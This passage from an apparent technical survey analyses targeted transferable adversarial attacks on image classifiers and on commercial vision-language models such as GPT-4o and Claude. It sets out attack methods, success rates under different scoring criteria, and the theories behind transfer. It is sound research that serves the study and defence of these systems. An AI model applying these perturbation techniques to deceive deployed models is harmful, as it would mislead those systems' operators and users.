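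UnivIntruder depends heavily on knowing which other classes the target model has. When Xu and colleagues left out the names of those classes and only moved pictures towards "hen", the attack's success rate on ImageNet ResNets fell from 77.6% to 20.4%. On CIFAR-10, which has only nine other classes, leaving out their names lowered the rate from 98.5% to 81.4%. Rewording the class names only lowered the ImageNet rate to 74.5%, and adding 1,000 irrelevant names left it at 77.3%, so hiding the exact wording of a class list gives a model's owner little protection against this attack.

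### Models that learn new classes

A model's class list can also change after the attacker has finished. In class-incremental learning, the model's owner adds classes in stages and retrains it each time, usually with little or none of the old data. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether targeted examples still work after these updates. The models were first trained on ten classes from CIFAR-100 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and ten more were added at each stage. The attacker had the first model and targeted one of its ten classes. The added classes were not in the surrogate's class list, unlike GAKer's unseen classes.

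Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of old adversarial examples to drift. Training on new classes changes how the model represents the old ones, so the perturbation that used to lead to the target now points elsewhere or is too small. The growing class list must also make the task harder, since the target ends up competing with 99 other classes instead of nine. The model may also forget the target class, and if it no longer recognises real bicycles, it is unlikely to classify a perturbed image as one.

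Their method, SAE, makes one universal perturbation and tries to keep it from depending on details of the first model. It makes three main changes:

- CLIP supplies a description of the target that does not change when the victim is retrained. The perturbation moves pictures towards the target's name and away from the names of the other classes.
- The first model still supplies gradients, which keep the perturbation tied to the kind of network under attack.
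- A filter removes training pictures that already resemble the target, such as a bicycle photographed on a road when the target is "road". Random changes of scale, position and rotation add variety to the rest.

The attacker needs no training data from the victim but must know the names of all the classes, including those the owner has not yet added. This is a strong assumption for a model whose future classes are not supposed to be fixed in advance.

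The main measure is the targeted success rate, averaged over all ten stages and ten target classes. The table gives it in per cent for several ways of retraining on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning uses only the new classes, replay mixes in stored images from earlier classes, and iCaRL and PodNet also use the previous model's outputs or features to limit forgetting. Ordinary accuracy is also averaged over the stages.

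| Retraining | Ordinary accuracy | Momentum attack | UnivIntruder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 26.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| Replay | 58.4 | 13.4 | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| iCaRL | 62.9 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 36.5 |
| PodNet | 55.7 | 44.2 | 42.2 | 85.3 |
| Average of all nine methods | 59.6 | 21.6 | 32.5 | 50.1 |

SAE's 9.4% average under fine-tuning is what one would expect if the attack almost stopped working after the first update, since an attack that always succeeded at the first stage and never again would average 10%. Under PodNet, even the plain momentum attack keeps much of its effect. This fits the drift explanation if PodNet keeps the old features more stable, but measuring drift directly would give better evidence.

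On the ImageNet classes, SAE averaged 29.7%, the momentum attack 20.8% and UnivIntruder 2.1%. Liu, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 31.28% across both datasets, which is the difference in percentage points between SAE and the mean of six other attacks. Compared with the best of the six on each dataset, SAE's gain is 17.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on ImageNet. GAKer and CGNC averaged under 1% on both datasets, whereas random guessing would average about 2.9% over the ten stages. These two attacks had probably failed from the start, so their results provide little evidence about how well examples survive retraining.

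The results for separate stages are less complete. SAE's average over both datasets is 39.9% with the first stage and 35.5% without it. If both figures cover the same runs, the rate must have been about 80% at the first stage and fallen by more than half on average once retraining began. Under replay and iCaRL, SAE's rate dropped noticeably after the model had learned about 70 classes. Liu, Liu and colleagues think that the fixed store of old examples was full by then and the model was losing its earlier knowledge.

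SAE's success also varied by target, averaging 87.2% for "bicycle" and 18.2% for "cloud" over five retraining methods on CIFAR-100. The paper's text gives a rate above 50% for every target, but five of the ten are below 50% in its results. The paper's explanation is that the victims had degraded on the difficult classes. Comparing each target's success rate with the victim's accuracy on real pictures of that class at each stage would test this.

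### Targets given as text or pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in free text, so they may have no class list. The attacker can describe the target in words or supply a picture of it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the answer describes the target's content rather than the original picture's. Other researchers also accept answers that describe both, which can change the result considerably.

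In a 2025 paper at the security conference CCS, Xu and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups. They used 100 pictures, the target "hen" and a budget of 16/255. The figures are percentages of answers from three commercial models that are now old.

| Content of the answer | Claude-3.5-Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 52 | 34 | 16 |
| Original and target | 28 | 30 | 38 |
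| Both, with the target described as an unnatural layer | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| Some third class | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Original only | 16 | 20 | 18 |

Xu and colleagues count the first two groups as successes, which gives success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% for the three models. If the target has to replace the original, the rates are 52%, 34% and 16%. A simple search for the word "hen" would also count the third group and give 80%, 74% and 78%, making the models look almost equally vulnerable. This would be misleading, because in that group the model had detected the manipulation.

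When the target is a picture, the victim's answer may have to match several things in it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and used GPT-4o to check which of them matched the victim's description. They also had the victim describe both the attacked picture and the target picture, and used a language model to score how similar the descriptions were, counting a score above 0.3 as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent for the same attack on 100 pictures, with a budget of 16.

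| Criterion | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one keyword | 82 | 75 | 31 |
| More than half of the keywords | 54 | 53 | 18 |
| All keywords | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95 | 78 | 29 |

The paper's title gives a success rate of over 90%, as measured by the similarity score. For the same model, only 13% of the descriptions contained all the listed keywords. Few of the successes under the looser criteria can be accidental, though. An older attack that succeeded in at most 2% of cases by the similarity score still matched at least one keyword in 4% to 9% of cases, which is a rough estimate of how often a match occurs by chance.

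*DarkLLM* (2026) tested the same attack on six commercial models and reported targeted success rates between 34% and 66%. These lower figures don't contradict the original paper, since the victims and some settings may differ, but they suggest that 95% is not typical.

All these rates are for changing the apparent content of a whole picture. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) distinguishes this from the narrower goal of getting one chosen answer to one question while leaving unrelated content alone. A perturbation that makes a model describe a street scene as a hen would achieve the first goal, but it would fail at the second if the attacker only wanted to change the colour the model reports for a car.

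## Explanations of class-dependent transfer

Most explanations of transfer were written for untargeted attacks, and they explain why an adversarial image that one model misclassifies tends to be misclassified by another. An explanation of targeted transfer must also account for the class that the second model assigns to the image, which several of the best-known explanations don't do.

### Linear behaviour and nearby boundaries

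One early idea is that neural networks behave too linearly on inputs unlike their training data. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, credit it to Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. In a linear model, a fixed perturbation changes a given logit by the same amount on every picture. If two models learned nearly the same weights from the same data, the perturbation would change both models' logits by nearly the same amounts, and they would usually make the same mistake.

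A linear explanation fits universal perturbations well but iterative targeted attacks poorly. In a linear model, the logit loss has the same gradient everywhere, so an attack with steps of 2 and a budget of 16 would finish after eight steps. *On Success and Simplicity* reports that the attack kept improving long after that. Random resizing would allow some later improvement even in a linear model, because the gradient would vary between steps. But a linear model can hardly explain why, on the surrogate itself, Liu and colleagues' single-step targeted attacks almost never reached the target while their iterative attack always did.

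Tramèr and colleagues mainly studied how close the boundaries of different models are. For a picture *x* and a direction *d* of length one, they measured how far they could move before model *f* changed its answer,

$$m_f(x, d) = \min\{\, r > 0 : f(x + r d) \neq f(x) \,\},$$

and compared this distance between models. They moved towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test picture of another class, and towards a random input. The models were logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained on MNIST and on a set of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless.

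For most pairs of models, the surrogate's and victim's decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the original image. For two neural networks on MNIST, the boundaries were on average 0.32 apart in the adversarial direction, while the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the image. An attack that goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the victim's as well. With a victim trained on adversarial examples, the gap was 0.63, which is still small compared with the attack's perturbation length of 5.

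These measurements don't cover boundaries between two wrong classes, because *m* counts any change of answer. For example, suppose the victim is an exact copy of the surrogate, except that near every husky picture it swaps the logits for "malamute" and "airliner". It still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, as long as no malamute or airliner picture lies that close to a husky. The boundary around "husky" is in the same place on both models, so every untargeted example made from a husky picture transfers. But a targeted example that the surrogate classifies as "airliner" never transfers, because the victim classifies it as "malamute".

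Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this when they mapped the decision regions. The true class's boundary was in nearly the same place on all the models, but the wrong classes beyond it differed between models. A direct test would be to move along the line from an image to its targeted adversarial example and compare the distances at which the two models first predict the target class.

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) discuss two objections to the boundary explanation. The first is that targeted and untargeted transfer rates differ, although models with similar boundaries should give the same answers. The second is that rates change when the surrogate and the victim swap roles, although similarity works both ways. Katzir and Elovici reply that whether an example transfers depends only on where the victim's boundaries lie relative to the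 original and altered images. This is true but nearly a restatement, since two images are on opposite sides of a boundary when the model gives them different answers. A simpler answer to the second objection is that swapping the models changes which examples the attacker makes.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a surrogate and 100 victim models on MNIST that differed only in their random initial weights. From each of 1,000 images they made 100 adversarial examples close to the surrogate's decision boundary, then measured the share of victims that each example fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.02 among examples made from the same image and 0.18 over all examples. Transfer therefore depended mostly on the original image and very little on which perturbation the attacker chose. These figures are for untargeted transfer, and the choice of target class might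 well matter more than the choice of untargeted perturbation.

### How many directions two models share

Adversarial examples for a picture fill a region with many dimensions, and Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many of these dimensions two models share. They looked for the largest possible set of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each raise the loss by at least γ. If *g* is the gradient, a step of length ε straight along it raises the loss by about ε‖*g*‖. Let *a* = γ / (ε‖*g*‖) be the fraction of this increase that the attacker needs. Each perturbation's cosine with *g* must then be at least *a*. The squared cosines between *g* and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most one, so the number *k* of such perturbations satisfies

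$$k \le \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

An attacker who needs only a fifth of the largest possible increase can use up to 25 directions, but one who needs half of it can use at most four.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, for two small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the victim. The abstract gives 25 as the dimension of the space, but for two convolutional networks the figures were only 15 and 2. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the shared directions may have led the victim to several different classes. A targeted attack usually needs a larger perturbation, and by the formula above it would have fewer directions to choose from.

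They also made perturbations without using any model. To attack models that tell handwritten 3s from 7s, they moved each picture along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This lowered accuracy from at least 98% to 39% for a linear model, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional one. They prove, for two classes only, that such perturbations transfer under certain conditions on the data. For all ten digits, they moved each picture towards the average of a chosen target digit, and accuracy fell to between 2% and 66%. They report only accuracy, not how often the models gave the chosen digit.

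### A proof that shared perturbations exist

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that two accurate models must share adversarial perturbations if the images come from a smooth generator. The generator turns a list *z* of independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. In the simplest case, smoothness means that moving *z* by a distance *r* moves the image by at most *Lr*, for some constant *L*.

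Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share *q* of ordinary pictures, and that no class's share of the pictures exceeds one half when *q* is added to it. Then the share of pictures for which a single perturbation of length at most *Lr* changes both classifiers' answers is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-r^2/2} - 2q.$$

With *r* = 2 and *q* = 0.05, this is 73%. If *z* is long and the generator is smooth enough, a perturbation of length 2*L* is small compared with a typical image.

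The theorem covers only untargeted transfer, because the two classifiers may change to different wrong classes. It also doesn't imply that an attacker who sees only one classifier would find the shared perturbation.

The inequality from which they derive the theorem can be used to show why a fixed target is harder. If a set of *z* values has probability *p*, then at least a share

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r\big)$$

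of all *z* values lies within a distance *r* of it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the set to be the pictures that both models assign to the target class, and suppose that there are *K* equally common classes and that the second model agrees with the first on 95% of the pictures that the first assigns to the target. Then *p* = 0.95/*K*. With *r* = 2, at least 75% of pictures are within reach of the shared target region when there are ten classes, but the guarantee drops to about 13% with a thousand. If the models agree on 95% of pictures overall but not necessarily within the target class, a thousand classes leave no guarantee at all, since all the disagreements could fall on that one class.

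Having more classes makes untargeted attacks easier, as Fawzi and colleagues point out for a single classifier, but makes targeted attacks harder. This is consistent with targeted transfer rates being much higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the victim's loss as linear near the original picture. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient *g*ₛ, the victim's loss, with gradient *g*ᵥ, rises by about

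$$\varepsilon \, \frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = \varepsilon \, \lVert g_v \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the gradients. An attacker with full access to the victim could raise it by ε‖*g*ᵥ‖, so the cosine is the share of that effect which survives transfer. A victim with large gradients is easier to fool from any surrogate. They add a third factor, the amount by which the surrogate's loss would change if it had different training data, because an attack that relies on accidents of one training set is unlikely to transfer.

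They tested these ideas on distinguishing handwritten 8s from 9s and on detecting Android malware. Higher cosines were associated with better transfer, and surrogates kept simple during training transferred better than more complex ones of the same type. Both tasks have only two classes, so each input has only one possible wrong label, and these experiments can't distinguish targeted from untargeted transfer.

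The approximation is easy to extend to more classes. On the victim, the target overtakes class *j* if

$$\delta \cdot (\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_j) > z_j(x) - z_t(x).$$

The gap on the right-hand side is larger for a lower-ranked target, so the attack needs a larger perturbation or better alignment. The model makes a different mistake when the perturbation raises a rival class's score faster than the target's, as in the earlier example with two input values.

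Alignment also gives a rough prediction for ensembles. Suppose that all the models' gradients have the same length and that every pair has cosine *c*. The sum of *k* surrogates' gradients then has a cosine with the victim's gradient of

$$\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)c}}.$$

For *c* = 0.02, which is in the range that Liu and colleagues measured, four surrogates raise the cosine from 0.02 to 0.039. The targeted transfer rates in their study rose much more than twofold. These results are compatible because many targets may have been only slightly short of success, and the formula describes only the first step of a 100-step attack.

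### Bounds from gradients and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) is named after a method for training groups of models between which adversarial examples transfer poorly. It also derives limits on transfer that hold beyond the first step, by restricting how fast gradients can change. A model is β-smooth if moving the image by a distance *r* changes its loss gradient by at most β*r*.

In the most favourable case, the attack always reaches the target on the surrogate and both models classify every ordinary picture correctly. The share *P* of pictures for which the victim also gives the target class then satisfies

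$$P \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon + c_s + \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2S}}{\varepsilon + c_v},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ε is the greatest length of the perturbation and *S* is the lowest cosine between the two models' loss gradients, over all inputs and all classes. With *x′* the adversarial example made from *x*, and *J*ₛ and *J*ᵥ the losses on the surrogate and the victim, the other two symbols are

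$$c_s = \max_x \frac{\min_j J_s(x', j) - J_s(x, t) + \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert \nabla_x J_s(x, t) \rVert_2}, \qquad c_v = \min_x \frac{\min_j J_v(x', j) - J_v(x, t) - \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert \nabla_x J_v(x, t) \rVert_2}.$$

Without the β terms, each fraction is roughly the negative of the distance to the target class, estimated from the gradient at the original image. So −*c*ₛ is this distance for the easiest image on the surrogate, and −*c*ᵥ is this distance for the hardest image on the victim.

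A little algebra shows when the bound is informative. It exceeds zero only if

$$c_v > c_s + \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2S},$$

which requires the hardest picture on the victim to be closer to the target than the easiest picture on the surrogate, with some distance to spare. If the victim is an exact copy of the surrogate, every example transfers and *S* = 1, but *c*ᵥ can't exceed *c*ₛ, so the bound guarantees nothing.

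With gradient cosines as low as those Liu and colleagues measured, *S* is at most 0.04 and the last term is at least 1.39ε. Since *c*ₛ can't be below −ε, *c*ᵥ would have to be positive. A positive *c*ᵥ would mean that the victim is less confident in its answer for every adversarial example than it was in the target class for the original image. This practically never happens with a random target on ImageNet.

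*TRS* describes the bound as a positive constant minus a multiple of √(1 − *S*), which would make gradient similarity the deciding factor. The constant is positive only if *c*ᵥ exceeds *c*ₛ, and there is no general reason to expect that.

The paper also gives an upper bound,

$$P \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_v}{\ell - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1 + \overline{S})/2}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2},$$

where ξₛ and ξᵥ are the models' average losses on ordinary pictures, ℓ is the lowest loss that either model gives to the target class on any ordinary picture, *B* is the greatest length of any loss gradient, and *S̄* is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. It too applies only if the denominator is positive.

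This bound can be informative only for small perturbations. Even if the gradients are always perpendicular and β is negligible, the denominator is positive only when ε*B* is below 0.586ℓ. To fool the surrogate on a picture that it classifies confidently, the attack has to bring the target's loss below that of the true class. Each loss can change by at most ε*B*, so ε*B* has to be at least about half of ℓ. The bound therefore covers budgets at most 17% above the smallest one that could fool the surrogate on such a picture, and a narrower range if the gradients are sometimes aligned. Attacks designed to transfer normally use far larger budgets than they need to fool the surrogate.

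The paper's experiments support its claim that dissimilar gradients alone are not enough to limit transfer. On CIFAR-10, a group of models trained only to have dissimilar gradients had 0.0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.01, while a group also trained to have smooth losses had 50.5%. These attacks were untargeted and had full access to the models. Smoothing also makes a single model harder to fool, so weaker transfer between the members can't explain the whole difference.

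### Disagreement between accurate models

Unlike most of this theory, the bound that Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, derive is about targeted attacks from the start. If the victim *v* does not give the target class, then either the surrogate *s* doesn't give it or the two models disagree. Therefore

$$P[v(x') \neq t] \;\le\; P[s(x') \neq t] + P[s(x') \neq v(x')].$$

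The attacker can't measure the last term. Zhao, Chu and colleagues replace it with the greatest disagreement between any two models in a set *H*,

$$P[v(x') \neq t] \;\le\; P[s(x') \neq t] + \max_{h, h' \in H} P[h(x') \neq h'(x')],$$

and add a small term for estimating these probabilities from a finite sample. They define *H* as all the classifiers that do well on the task and assume that it includes both the surrogate and the victim. Their version allows other measures of error, but these must satisfy the triangle inequality, as a count of disagreements does. The cross-entropy loss that they use to train their attack does not, so the attack lowers something related to the bound and not the bound itself.

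The greater difficulty is that *H* is too broad. A classifier trained to resist attacks can also classify ordinary images accurately, and in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues such a model almost never gave the target class. If *H* contains both that model and a surrogate that always gives the target class, the greatest disagreement is close to 1, so the bound allows the attack to fail almost every time. The bound could be informative for a narrower set, such as ordinarily trained convolutional networks, but the attacker would have to know that the victim belongs to that set.

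The first inequality is still useful because, once the surrogate always gives the target class, the victim's failure rate equals its rate of disagreement with the surrogate. Further improvement has to come from reducing that disagreement, which the success rate on the surrogate does not measure. This fits the relative cross-entropy results, where the loss with the lowest success rate on the surrogate had the highest success rate on every victim.

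The attack, M3D, tries to reduce disagreement directly. Zhao, Chu and colleagues train a generator against two surrogates, which also keep learning:

1. The generator alters a batch of pictures.
2. The generator's weights change to make both surrogates give the target class and to bring their outputs closer together.
3. The surrogates' weights change to push their outputs for the altered pictures apart, while both still classify the original pictures correctly.

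Training keeps pushing the surrogates to disagree in new ways, so the generator can't rely on patterns that only one fixed model responds to. M3D was the best generator in the benchmark, which is encouraging, though two surrogates can show only part of the disagreement possible within *H*.

*TRS* contains another limit on disagreement. If each model is wrong on at most a fraction η of ordinary pictures, the two disagree on at most a fraction 2η + ρ of adversarial ones, where ρ is the total variation distance between ordinary and adversarial pictures. For any yes-or-no test, the fractions of ordinary and adversarial pictures that pass differ by at most ρ. The limit covers cases where the two models make different mistakes as well as cases where the attack fails to fool the victim. Few other proofs in this area cover both.

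However, this limit is uninformative when a successful attack uses one target class. For example, the test could be whether the surrogate assigns a picture to that class. With a thousand equally common classes, about 0.1% of ordinary pictures pass and every adversarial picture does, so ρ is at least 0.999. Giving each picture its own target avoids this problem, but ρ would still be large if any detector could reliably tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones.

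### Features of the target class

According to the feature explanation, two models can respond to the same perturbation because they learned similar patterns from similar data. Relabelling tests by Ilyas and colleagues support this explanation. The models may still make different mistakes because they may give different weights to those patterns.

Two accurate models that use different features can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing them. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by changing two central pixels in pictures of 3s and 7s. In a 3, one of the two values was positive and the other negative, while in a 7 both had the same sign. A linear model can't use this clue, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and predict the digit perfectly. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two kinds of model. Afterwards, ordinary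 gradient attacks still fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model, but neither attack worked on the other model.

Robust features, which remain useful after small changes to a picture, may matter more for targeted transfer between dissimilar models. Several earlier results suggest this. For example, Everywhere Attack produced recognisable birds on a grey image, other models recognised a generator's perturbations without any photograph, and Clarifai gave fruit labels when the target was "rosehip".

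Surrogates trained to resist attacks provide another kind of evidence. A robust surrogate ignores many faint patterns, so an attacker has to build larger ones to make it predict the target class. If these look more like the target, they should fool a wider range of victims. Zeng and colleagues found that a slightly robust ResNet-50 nearly tripled the logit attack's success rate on Inception-v3 but somewhat lowered it on VGG-16. In *The Scissors Effect*, a robust surrogate also did better than an ordinary one on both victims. The small loss on VGG-16 makes sense if ordinarily trained networks of similar design share many non-robust features, which an attack on a robust surrogate does not exploit.

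The relabelling tests seem to conflict with this, because a new model learned much less from examples made on a resistant model than from ordinary ones. But those tests used small CIFAR-10 images and presumably a small perturbation budget, which may not have been enough to add robust features of the target class.

Smoothness could also explain why resistant surrogates transfer well. Training against attacks usually makes the loss change less sharply, and Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates with more stable losses transfer better even on tasks with two classes. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train one surrogate on adversarial examples and another with a penalty on large gradients, match their average gradient size, and use both to attack the same victims. If the first still had the higher targeted transfer rate, smoothness couldn't be the whole reason.

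### Overfitting to the surrogate

The explanations so far concern the models, while overfitting concerns the attack's search. The search may find a perturbation that works only on the surrogate, even though another within the same budget would work on both models.

The benchmark provides good evidence that such perturbations exist. On the four vision transformers, L2T reached the target for nearly three quarters of the pictures and the logit attack for about a tenth, with the same surrogate, budget and number of steps. So for most pictures, some perturbation within the budget led both ResNet-50 and a given transformer to the chosen class, but the logit attack usually missed it. L2T also failed almost every time on the models trained to resist attacks, so a suitable perturbation within the budget may not exist for them.

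Overfitting also explains why random resizing, ensembles and mixed-in features help, and why extra steps are worth much more when the inputs vary.

Demontis and colleagues' results on simple and complex surrogates fit this account, because the loss of a complex model has more local optima that depend on its training data. They warn that complexity can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so their results can't explain why ResNet-50 is a better surrogate than VGG-16.

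When an adversarial example fails to transfer, the victim model might still output the true class or might output a third one. Overfitting doesn't explain which, and predicting the outcome requires knowing something about the victim's boundaries or features.

### Which explanations compete

The table sets out what each explanation predicts. "Open" means that the explanation makes no prediction without further assumptions.

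| Explanation | More steps | Lower-ranked targets | Several surrogates | Different mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear behaviour | little gain once the budget is used up | harder | modest gain | rare if the weights are similar |
| Close boundaries around the true class | open | open | open | possible |
| Gradient alignment | open after the first step | harder | better alignment | a rival gains faster than the target |
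| Disagreement between models | help only if they reduce disagreement | open | help if the surrogates differ | part of the disagreement |
| Shared features | help if they build up the target's features | harder if the picture has few of them | favour common features | models weigh features differently |
| Overfitting | help with varied inputs, much less without | open | help | open |

The results on target rank do little to distinguish between these explanations, because all those that make a prediction make the same one. The same is largely true of the results on ensembles. The results on the number of steps are more useful. Targeted attacks keep improving over many steps if the inputs vary, which counts against a purely linear explanation and is consistent with overfitting. Models also sometimes misclassify the same adversarial example as different classes, which counts against the simplest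 linear explanation. Waseda and colleagues found this even between models with the same architecture and initial weights, which should have learned very similar functions.

Three of the explanations, based on class boundaries, gradient alignment and disagreement between models, describe the same geometry. The boundary between two classes is the set of images where their logits are equal, and the gradient of the difference between those logits is perpendicular to it. Disagreement between two models is the share of adversarial examples that fall between one model's boundaries and the other's. Poorly aligned gradients and frequent disagreement may therefore be the same effect, measured near a single image or over a whole set.

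Shared features are a possible cause of this geometry. If two networks learn the same patterns for "airliner", their logits for that class rise in similar directions and their boundaries lie close together. Conversely, in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with altered digits, different features produced different adversarial directions. Evidence that boundaries are close therefore doesn't count against the shared-features explanation.

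Some of the explanations compete. If targeted transfer were low because the models' target regions don't overlap, no attack on the surrogate could do much better, whereas overfitting implies that a better search would succeed. L2T's results favour overfitting for undefended models at the usual budget. There are also competing explanations of whether a successful targeted perturbation contains robust or non-robust features, though the answer may well depend on how similar the two models are. An attack from ResNet-50 on another convolutional network can exploit faint patterns that both have learned, but ResNet-50 probably shares fewer of these with a transformer.
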